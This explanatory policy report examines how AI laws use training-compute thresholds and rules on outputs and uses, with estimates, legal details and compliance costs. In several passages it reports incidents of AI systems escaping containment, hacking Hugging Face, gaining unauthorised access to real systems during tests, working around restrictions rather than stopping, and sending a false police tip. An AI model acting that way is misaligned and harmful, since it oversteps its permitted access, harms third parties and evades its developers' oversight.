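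Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and the model uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model five months later. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network, about 37 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

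6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek's V3 was trained with less than a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, yet in DeepSeek's own tests it matched or beat the Llama model on most benchmarks. Under the EU's 10^25 rule, Llama 3.1 405B is presumed to pose systemic risk, but V3 is not. Using all 671 billion of V3's parameters in the formula would give about 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place it above the threshold.

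Many developers now keep N and D secret, so outsiders have to estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of the chips' capacity that the developer uses. A LessWrong comment on *My picture of the present in AI* uses this method for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. About 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips can perform 4 × 10^20 operations a second, or 1.3 × 10^27 operations over three months at 40% of capacity. The commenter concludes that about 10^27 is a reasonable guess. Every input is an estimate, so the result could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

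Another way to estimate a model's training compute is from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute and uses it to estimate the compute of other models. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.2. The largest error it lists for a single model is for DeepSeek-V2, which was trained with 10^24 operations but scored as if it had used 4.6 × 10^24. Because the method relies on capability tracking compute, its errors also show how much a model's capability can differ from what its compute would predict. The difference is largest for models from efficient developers.

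### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 as of mid-2025, from twelve developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection, Saudi Aramco, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu. Another 22 models are probably below the line, but Epoch could not rule them out. Only two models, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch labels the estimate for Claude Opus 4 "speculative". For several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch gives no figure and judges only that they are above 10^25.

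Less data is available on more recent training runs. As of September 2026, the largest run Epoch AI knew of was still that of Grok 4, a model from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations. Larger runs have probably taken place, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows the compute used to train leading language models growing fivefold a year.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Basis of the estimate |
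|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Chips and training time (Epoch AI) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 6ND |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6ND |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Rated high-precision (Epoch AI) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores (Epoch AI) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with earlier Claude models; speculative (Epoch AI) |
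| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Largest known run (Epoch AI) |
| Claude Mythos | April 2026 | about 10^27 | Guess from chips and training time (*My picture of the present in AI*) |

The total number of models above 10^26 at the end of 2026 is available only as a forecast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolated past trends to about 30 notable models by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Its middle forecast rises to 235 by 2030. These figures count each large training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it, count as one model. A law that counted every post-trained version separately would cover more models.

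### What the total leaves out

Better algorithms most directly weaken compute as a proxy for capability. If a new training method needs only a third of the compute to reach a given level of ability, a threshold has to fall by two-thirds to keep covering that level. The researcher Sara Hooker warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler recognized the problem in 2024, but replied that the relationship between compute and capability would probably shift gradually. They also argued that a developer cannot evade a threshold by simply using less compute, because with the same algorithms it would get a worse model. That is true at any one moment, but algorithms can improve over the years a law stays in force.

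In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model learns more per operation than it would from ordinary text, because the outputs reflect much of what the large model has already learned. The formula 6ND for the small model's compute leaves out all the compute used to train the large one.

Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for solving problems correctly, can make one model much more capable than another with a similar pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. They scored 127 and 149 for capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The scores appear to be from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The leading score on that index has risen by about 14 points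 a year since September 2024, so the 22-point gap equals around a year and a half of progress.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories pace themselves by pretraining loss instead, but this measure has the same weakness. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. A limit on pretraining would also encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, according to Lorica's account of Anthropic's position. A legal threshold that counted only pretraining compute would create the same incentive.

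Training compute excludes the compute a model uses when it runs. Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 10^14 operations to produce a 500-token answer. If it first works through 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much compute and often gives a much better answer, but its training compute stays the same. For this reason, Epoch AI does not use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as o1.

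Trends in capability and compute provide some of the best evidence that these factors matter. According to Epoch AI, the leading capability score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, against 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Training compute has grown fivefold a year over the whole period since 2020, so something other than faster growth in compute must account for much of the difference. Scale also does not guarantee a lead in capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

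Compute is still a useful rough proxy for capability. A model trained with 10^26 operations is nearly always far more capable than one trained with 10^22, and the vast majority of AI models are far below any legal threshold. But the proxy fails among models within a factor of about ten of the frontier, where legislatures have set their thresholds.

### How counting rules change the total

Suppose a company uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations to pretrain a model, and post-training makes up a fifth of the total. The total is then 1.06 × 10^26, just above the American threshold. If the law counted only pretraining, the model would be exempt.

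Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute. They argue that the scaling laws describe pretraining, and that fine-tuning usually used only about 1% as much compute. The second reason is weaker now, since Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates of 10 to 20% for post-training in 2025. Heim and Koessler's third reason matters more for competition. Developers fine-tune a popular model thousands of times, and if each had to recalculate the total and retest the model, the burden would fall on small downstream companies. California includes later training in the total but avoids most of this problem by applying its threshold to the compute a developer used itself.

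Under the EU Act's preamble, compute used to generate synthetic data (training text written by another model) also counts toward the threshold. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a model with 400 billion active parameters would use 4 × 10^24 operations to write 5 trillion tokens, more than DeepSeek used to train V3. Together with a training run of V3's size, the total would be 7.3 × 10^24, still below the European threshold. If a law also counted the compute used to train the model that wrote the data, say 3.8 × 10^25, the new model would be far above the threshold.

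The word "operation" is also open to some interpretation. An H100 chip performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and California's law counts both alike. A company that switched to 8-bit arithmetic and kept the same chips equally busy for the same time would double its legal total. The formula 6ND doesn't depend on precision, but estimates from hardware do, which is one reason outsiders disagree about how much compute the largest models used.

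### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Some took considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread about the news, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

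The disclosure surprised people who follow these numbers closely. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in that thread, had estimated that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but he now thinks several of those models were below 10^26. He expects that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 were above it. Anthropic also seems to have expected larger runs. In March 2025 it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger (note reproduced in Willison, 2025). Twenty-one months later, most new Claude models were still below 10^26 operations.

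McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects faster progress as AI does more of the research, even if training runs grow little. He still considers compute essential, but he wants regulators to look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single run. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the fullest summary of his post in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

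"Most" implies that at least one Claude model was above 10^26, so Anthropic almost certainly remains a large frontier developer under the state laws. But nearly all the duties in California's SB 53 apply only to frontier models, and a model below the threshold is not one, even if a large frontier developer built it. Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report when it releases such a model, and its safety framework does not have to cover it. If thieves stole the model's weights and people died as a result, the theft would not count as a critical safety incident. A few duties, such as the ban on retaliating against whistleblowers, apply to the whole company. Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its smaller models anyway, but it could stop without breaking SB 53. New York and Illinois have copied California's definitions, so their laws will have the same gap starting in January.

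An entire company would also be exempt from all three laws if its largest training run took 9 × 10^25 operations, even with $10 billion in revenue and a model as good as Anthropic's. The threshold favors developers that train efficiently, as the leading laboratories usually do. A less skilled rival that needed twice the compute for the same result would be covered.

The EU's lower threshold covers some of the models that California's misses. Anthropic must still meet the EU's systemic-risk duties for any Claude model sold in Europe that was trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operations. Californians would benefit indirectly from the testing and security, though the incident reports would go to EU regulators rather than to California's.

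McCandlish also says that relying solely on a threshold of 10^26 left a serious incident outside the rules. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Pho (2026) reports, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that the state decided the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is weaker evidence against the compute threshold than it looks, because few incidents that hurt nobody are reportable under SB 53, and an intrusion like this could well have gone unreported even with a threshold of 10^25.

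Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, which the investor David Sacks opposes. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks lowering the threshold from 10^26 would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two figures. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it while the other companies keep their compute totals secret. Limiting the rule to large developers matters at least as much as the threshold itself. On Epoch's list from mid-2025, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 raises the number of developers above it from two to twelve, and the additional ones include Mistral and Inflection, which are far smaller than Google.

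The worst news, according to backslashN, is for international agreements, because proposals to slow AI by monitoring large computing clusters assume that dangerous models need them. Nesov replies that whether they do depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the methods of 2026 are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 operations.

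### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms but say that critics expect too much of the measure. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an initial filter. It is cheap to measure and known early, so regulators can use it to identify models that deserve attention, then evaluate their capabilities to determine which precautions they need. They argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties, and that most AI law, including rules on discrimination, copyright and ordinary negligence, should ignore compute altogether. They compare the approach to the EU's Digital Services Act, under which an online platform must assess its risks once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not it has done anything wrong.

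One of the two possible errors is to include models that are harmless, or at least not dangerous in the way the law has in mind. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 3, which are unlikely to help anyone attack a power grid. It also includes GPT-4, which was the best model in the world in early 2023 but is now far behind. Including such models imposes little burden if the first duty is only to notify a regulator and run some tests, and in the EU a company can contest the presumption that its model poses a systemic risk. Small companies would still face some cost, and a regulator that has to look at 235 models in 2030 will need far more staff than one with a handful.

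The reply is much less helpful for capable models below the threshold, because evaluations can correct the filter's mistakes only for models above it, and nobody is obliged to evaluate the rest. A first filter should therefore be low enough to include many models, and few requirements should apply to each. The American threshold of 10^26 is high. Epoch AI dates the first model above it to February 2025, sixteen months after President Biden's order introduced it. A threshold above every existing model made some sense as an early warning when people expected the next generation of models to be much larger, but it makes less sense as a filter for models that can already find software vulnerabilities on their own.

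In the EU, the Commission can partly remedy this by designating smaller models. California's officials can only recommend a new definition to the legislature. SB 53 also has no second stage in which the state tests a model and then adds or removes duties, and the nearest equivalent is the company's own framework.

California may add a second stage. On November 18, 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations for independent testing of models throughout training, development and deployment, and called for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow" (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Read literally, those standards would cover capable models of any size, but they would also remove the protection the compute threshold now gives startups.

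Even a lowered threshold would need revising over time, because chips keep getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices followed, the computing that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $32 million two years later, and the $7 million needed for 10^25 operations would fall to about $3 million. Heim and Koessler list this as a reason to raise thresholds over time, and better algorithms as a reason to lower them. A fixed threshold would cover a company that uses old methods and 10^26 operations, but miss a leading laboratory's newer, better model trained with half the compute. If the company were small, the American states' revenue test would spare it most of the burden, but it would owe the full set of duties in Europe.

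## What do rules on outputs and uses require, and what do they miss?

Output rules avoid the counting problems of a compute threshold, because a law against fraud applies equally to a model trained with 10^24 operations and one trained with 10^27. They also account for much of the AI legislation in the United States. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, reviews the bills and reports that most state activity does not concern how companies build AI systems. A small company is therefore far more likely to come under a rule on use than under a frontier law.

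### Liability and consumer protection

An AI company can be liable for harm even without an AI statute. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the design had caused the death.

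The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers of software, including AI, strictly liable for deaths, injuries and property damage caused by defects. Victims do not have to show that the company was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The directive applies to companies of any size and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

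Consumer protection law lets a government act before any victim sues. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

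On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents after a series of safety incidents. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Such demands gather evidence for a possible lawsuit and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

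The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is looking at deception. A deception case depends on what a company told people, so a developer that advertises its caution takes on more risk than one that promises nothing. SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, because it holds them to their own frameworks. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general used deception law against OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

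### Bans on content

US and EU legislators have both acted against fake sexual images of real people, but they targeted different parties. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such an image without the person's consent and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove one after a valid request.

The EU has banned some of the AI tools that make non-consensual intimate deepfakes. Lawmakers agreed on the ban after a scandal and a campaign by 57 members of the European Parliament, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. The ban and a matching one for child sexual abuse material apply from December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bars companies from putting an AI system on the market if it is meant to make this material.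 It also bars them from selling a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the company has not taken "reasonable and adequate" steps to prevent that. Users break the ban only if they use a system for that purpose, not if they get such an image by accident.

### High-risk uses

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as "high-risk", including certain systems for hiring, education, policing and running critical infrastructure. The company that makes such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and assess the system against the Act before selling it. An employer or a bank that uses the system must follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee it and keep the logs for at least six months. A system's use determines whether these duties apply,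 but almost all of them concern the process of developing and operating it.

The EU has postponed these duties. Those for stand-alone systems were due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Those for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers were due in August 2027 and will now apply from August 2, 2028. According to the amending regulation's preamble, the EU postponed the duties because technical standards were late, national authorities were not ready, and the burden of compliance was "heavier than expected".

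The postponement comes with a grace period for existing systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. An established company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged, while a startup that launches an equivalent tool two months later must meet every duty. This advantage may not last long, because AI products need frequent redesign.

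Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The original act would have required developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care against discrimination, with annual impact assessments. The R Street Institute, which favours lighter regulation, objected in *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation* that the act imposed compliance procedures on the whole supply chain. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

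The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the earlier AI Act's duty of care and impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. The new law applies to software that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care or essential public services. A landlord with twelve flats, for example, might use such software to score applicants.

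1. Before using a score, the landlord must tell applicants about the software. A prominent public notice is enough.
2. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the landlord must explain in plain language what part the software played and how to ask for more information.
3. On request, the landlord must let the applicant correct wrong personal data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision. That person must have training and the authority to overrule the software, and may not simply default to its output.
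4. The landlord must keep records for three years.

The developer must give the landlord a description of the software's intended uses, its known limits and the kinds of data used to train it. The state's attorney general has until January 1, the day the duties begin, to write rules on what the explanations should contain.

Colorado's legislators had clearly followed the complaints about earlier bills. Their law exempts advertising, so it would not cover an employer's job advertisement on social media, as Texas's HB 1709 might have. It also exempts calculators and spell-checkers, which suggests how broad the basic definition is. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a consumer advocacy group, complains in *Colorado legislature again amends landmark AI law* that the law also exempts many industries likely to use the software it regulates.

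A less obvious exemption helps the largest developers. The law doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets it or intends it for these decisions and its terms of use forbid them. OpenAI could therefore avoid most of the duties by adding a paragraph to its terms, while a startup that builds a tenant-scoring product on OpenAI's model would count as a developer and have to provide the documents.

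Colorado's fines run up to $20,000 per violation. If a court counted each applicant separately, fifty missing explanations could cost a firm $1 million, the most California can seek for one violation of SB 53. Colorado's law includes a right to cure, so a firm that corrects its mistake promptly may pay much less.

### The case for regulating use

Rules on outputs and uses focus on the uses that can cause harm. The same model can write a birthday poem and reject a mortgage application, but only the rejection needs an explanation. Perault argues that rules based on a model's mathematics don't directly help consumers, because a criminal who commits fraud with AI is liable either way. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want separate rules for frontier companies, agree that many foreseeable misuses, such as identity fraud, are already illegal. A general-purpose model also has no fixed task to regulate.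 *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) contrasts such models with software built for one purpose and recommends rules on use and impact, with a small role for technical measures such as compute.

A company under an output rule can choose how to comply. To stop its image generator from producing illegal pictures, it might remove nudity from the training data, train the model to refuse, or scan each picture before the user sees it. If a startup finds a cheaper method that works as well, it can use that method and keep the savings, whereas a design standard would make it copy the incumbents.

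These rules also stay useful as technology changes. Congress passed HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, in 1996, and it still governs how hospitals handle patient data when they use AI. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* offers it as a model for that reason. The threshold of 10^26 operations, by contrast, did not cover most new Claude models three years after President Biden's order introduced it.

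A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that testing before release would also require an examiner to anticipate every tool a system might use, including tools that do not exist yet. It proposes instead that AI be regulated the way the law regulates driving or medicine, with continuous evaluation in the real world. This would still be a process duty, but it would apply to the activity rather than to the model.

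American process rules may also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech but recommends that any licensing scheme include free-speech protections. Output rules don't entirely avoid this problem, since a ban on content restricts expression much more directly than a reporting duty does.

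Some advocates of regulating use oppose making developers liable for misuse, which is one of the main kinds of output rule. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose comments Willison (2024) reproduces, wants rules on applications in areas such as health care and criminal justice. But he warns that if the makers of general-purpose models are liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to make them. The case above is much stronger for rules on the people who use AI than for holding developers liable for whatever those people do.

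### When the harm is too large to pay for

Some possible harms would cost more than even the largest developer owns, so the threat of having to pay for them deters too little. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at over $13 million when it assesses safety projects. At that value, an engineered pandemic that killed a million people would do over $13 trillion of damage, about two-fifths of what the American economy produces in a year.

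Ordinary insurance would not close the gap. A proposal in AI Frontiers, an online magazine, recommends catastrophe bonds instead. Investors in such a bond receive interest but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. They would probably demand higher interest from a careless laboratory, which would give it a reason to improve. But a $1 billion bond would cover less than 0.01% of the damage in this example, and no payment could compensate the people who died.

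This limit applies to a small class of harms. Courts routinely handle losses like those from a defective medical device or a wrongly rejected application for a flat, so the size of such losses is no reason to prefer process rules.

### When nobody can prove the cause

In the earlier example, a wealthy company would buy a $2 million precaution that prevented $5 million in expected harm. Suppose now that only one victim in five can prove what caused the harm. The precaution then saves the company only $1 million in expected payments, so even a company with unlimited money has no financial reason to buy it. A court could restore the incentive by multiplying damages by five, but it would have to know how many victims never sued.

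Proof is hard in AI cases because several companies may have shaped a system, and they hold its records. The EU's new liability directive shifts some of the burden of proof to them. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is likely. A developer with complete test records has a much better chance of rebutting that presumption, so the directive gives every software company a reason to keep such records, even though it does not require them. A small firm that did careful work but kept few records could lose a case that a large firm would win.

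Many victims, such as rejected tenants, never question the score used against them because they do not know that software produced it. Colorado's notices address this problem, so some of the paperwork that critics dislike makes an output rule usable. The notices will not lead to private lawsuits under the act, though, because only the attorney general can enforce it.

Some harms stay hidden even from governments. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, gives two examples from 2026. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and it has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute says this is partly because it is unclear what the reporting duty covers. Liability cannot deter harm that nobody connects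 to the company responsible, so output rules work better with a clear duty to report incidents.

### When the user is out of reach

Suppose a teenager uses a free app to make a fake sexual image of a classmate and posts it from an anonymous account. This is illegal in many places, but the police may never identify the teenager, and the classmate could not recover much money even if they did. A hosted service at least has logs, and perhaps payment details, that could help identify the user. Someone who runs a model on their own computer leaves no such records, which is a central problem with open-weight models.

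When wrongdoers are hard to find, legislators regulate businesses instead. The United States regulates platforms, while the EU regulates both platforms and the companies that sell the AI tools. Both approaches protect victims better than a right to sue someone they may be unable to find, but they shift the burden from the wrongdoer to a business that may have done little wrong.

A large customer could also shift the burden by contract, demanding that a small software vendor cover all losses from the use of its tool. Colorado's law limits this by voiding clauses that protect a party from the cost of its own discriminatory use of decision software, according to Mondaq's *Colorado governor signs SB 189 significantly amending the state's AI law*. The provision should help small vendors, which have little bargaining power. It also prevents rich vendors from attracting customers by promising to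 pay for the customers' mistakes, which a startup could not credibly promise.

### When the damage comes before release

Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened while companies were still testing their models. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos 5 model and an internal research model had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In a later analysis, Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, but Mythos 5 still took offensive actions.

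Anthropic reported more cases in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude acted in unintended ways on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the city's police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

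MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, conclude that policymakers must oversee how companies run their experiments, because the harm came before any outsider had access to the models. But that description does not fit Haiku 4.5, which had been on sale since October 2025. In that case, it mattered that Anthropic itself was running the model, not whether it had been released.

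Ordinary liability applies to a company's own tests. It works unusually well in one respect, because the developer is also the user, so a victim who learns of the damage knows whom to sue and can expect to be compensated. Rules that depend on a sale or a release are less well suited to harm from these tests. The EU's product liability and high-risk duties start when a product reaches the market, and the AI Act largely excludes earlier research and testing. Colorado's law concerns decisions about consumers, so it does not cover a false police tip. The FTC could argue that Anthropic misled its customers about safety, but the owners of the affected websites were not its customers. Criminal hacking laws usually require intent, which prosecutors would struggle to prove when a model acted against its developer's wishes.

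The known damage was small. Anthropic called the impact of the October cases minimal. It said its models never tried to hide what they did in the earlier cases, and that similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that assessment, though it also published the evidence and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The same mistake with a more capable model could do much more harm, and disconnecting the test environment would be a much better safeguard than a lawsuit afterwards. The Trump administration drew a similar conclusion. Its Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chair co-leads, announced that all AI companies must notify the government of incidents immediately and fix them, Curi reports. The administration adopted this process duty because of harm that output rules had not prevented.

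### Paperwork for thousands of firms

Rules on use can apply to every employer, landlord and lender that buys the software, whereas process rules on frontier models apply to perhaps ten companies. The developer of a hiring tool writes its documents once, but each business that uses the tool has to handle its own notices, explanations and record-keeping. If 2,000 Colorado businesses each spend 20 hours on this, the total is 40,000 hours, or about what twenty people work in a year.

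The EU has had to weaken a duty of this kind. Since February 2025, the AI Act had required every company that supplies or uses AI in its business to ensure that its staff understood the technology well enough, with no compute threshold. Although the EU had reason to defend its own law, it acknowledged in its 2026 amendments that the duty created an extra burden, "particularly for smaller enterprises", and now asks companies only to support staff in learning about AI.

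Exempting small firms would reduce the cost but leave people unprotected. A tenant rejected by a small landlord is in the same position as one rejected by a large landlord, whereas a company with a tiny training budget usually can't build the most dangerous models. Size is therefore a better basis for exemption from a law on frontier models than from a law on housing or employment decisions.

### How output standards become process rules

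China regulates the content that chatbots produce more strictly than any Western country does, mostly through checks before launch. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to produce material that incites subversion, promotes terrorism or harms national unity. A service that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities.

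A technical document known as TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, turned those aims into procedures. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, a developer had to:

- check at least 4,000 samples of its training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable
- keep a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords
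- test the model on at least 1,000 questions, with acceptable answers to at least 90%
- show that the model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones

The rule began as a standard for outputs and became a set of instructions for preparing data and running tests. A model can produce an unlimited number of answers, so no regulator can check them all. A government that wants to prevent forbidden answers, rather than punish them, has to rely on a sample taken in advance. Sampling also gives developers a reason to aim above the legal minimum. If the minimum is 90%, a model that gives acceptable answers 90% of the time would fail a 1,000-question test about half the time by chance, while a model that does so 92% of the time would pass about 99 times in 100.

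Europe's ban on sexual deepfakes has started to follow the same pattern. The regulation's preamble lists measures a company might take, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. Under the preamble, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. A company that wants to avoid a fine will adopt the listed measures and keep a record of doing so. The companies with the largest safety teams will mostly determine what counts as the state of the art, and a small company that makes an image generator will have to keep up with them.

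American regulators impose process duties through settlements. When the FTC settles a case over poor data security, it typically requires the company to run a security programme and pay for an outside assessment every two years, often for twenty years. If its investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI ends the same way, the two companies will have detailed duties on testing and security under a law that mentions neither AI nor compute. Their competitors would not have those duties, though many would probably treat the settlement as a guide to what the FTC expects.

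China's system affects competition more directly, because a company must pass the tests before it can earn money from the public. Companies that build on another firm's approved model, usually by paying for access, can often complete a simpler registration with local authorities instead. A Chinese startup can therefore avoid most of the testing if it becomes a customer of a company that has already done it.

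## What does compliance cost, and why might the cost favour large firms?

How much a firm gains by escaping a process rule depends on what compliance would have cost. Published estimates range from about 300 hours of staff time a year to €1.4 million per model, mostly because they count different work. Answering a government questionnaire takes far less work than testing a model. None of the estimates includes the cost of protecting a model's weights from theft.

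### What the estimates count

One of the lowest estimates comes from the US government. In a Federal Register notice (2024), the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and estimated that the work would take 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined. It expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them large, so it certified that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses.

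Under the proposal, a company would have had to email a notice each quarter, answer the department's follow-up questions within 30 days, and confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report. The 5,000 hours cover this correspondence but not the safety tests whose results the department wanted.

Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides the department's total of 5,000 hours by 15 companies and gets 333 hours each. The department's figures allow for at most 15 companies, so this is the lowest possible average; with five companies, it would be 1,000 hours. Trade groups, including the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told the department that its total was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in a California cost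 study that Rinehart cites, that would pay for about 5,700 to 8,100 hours.

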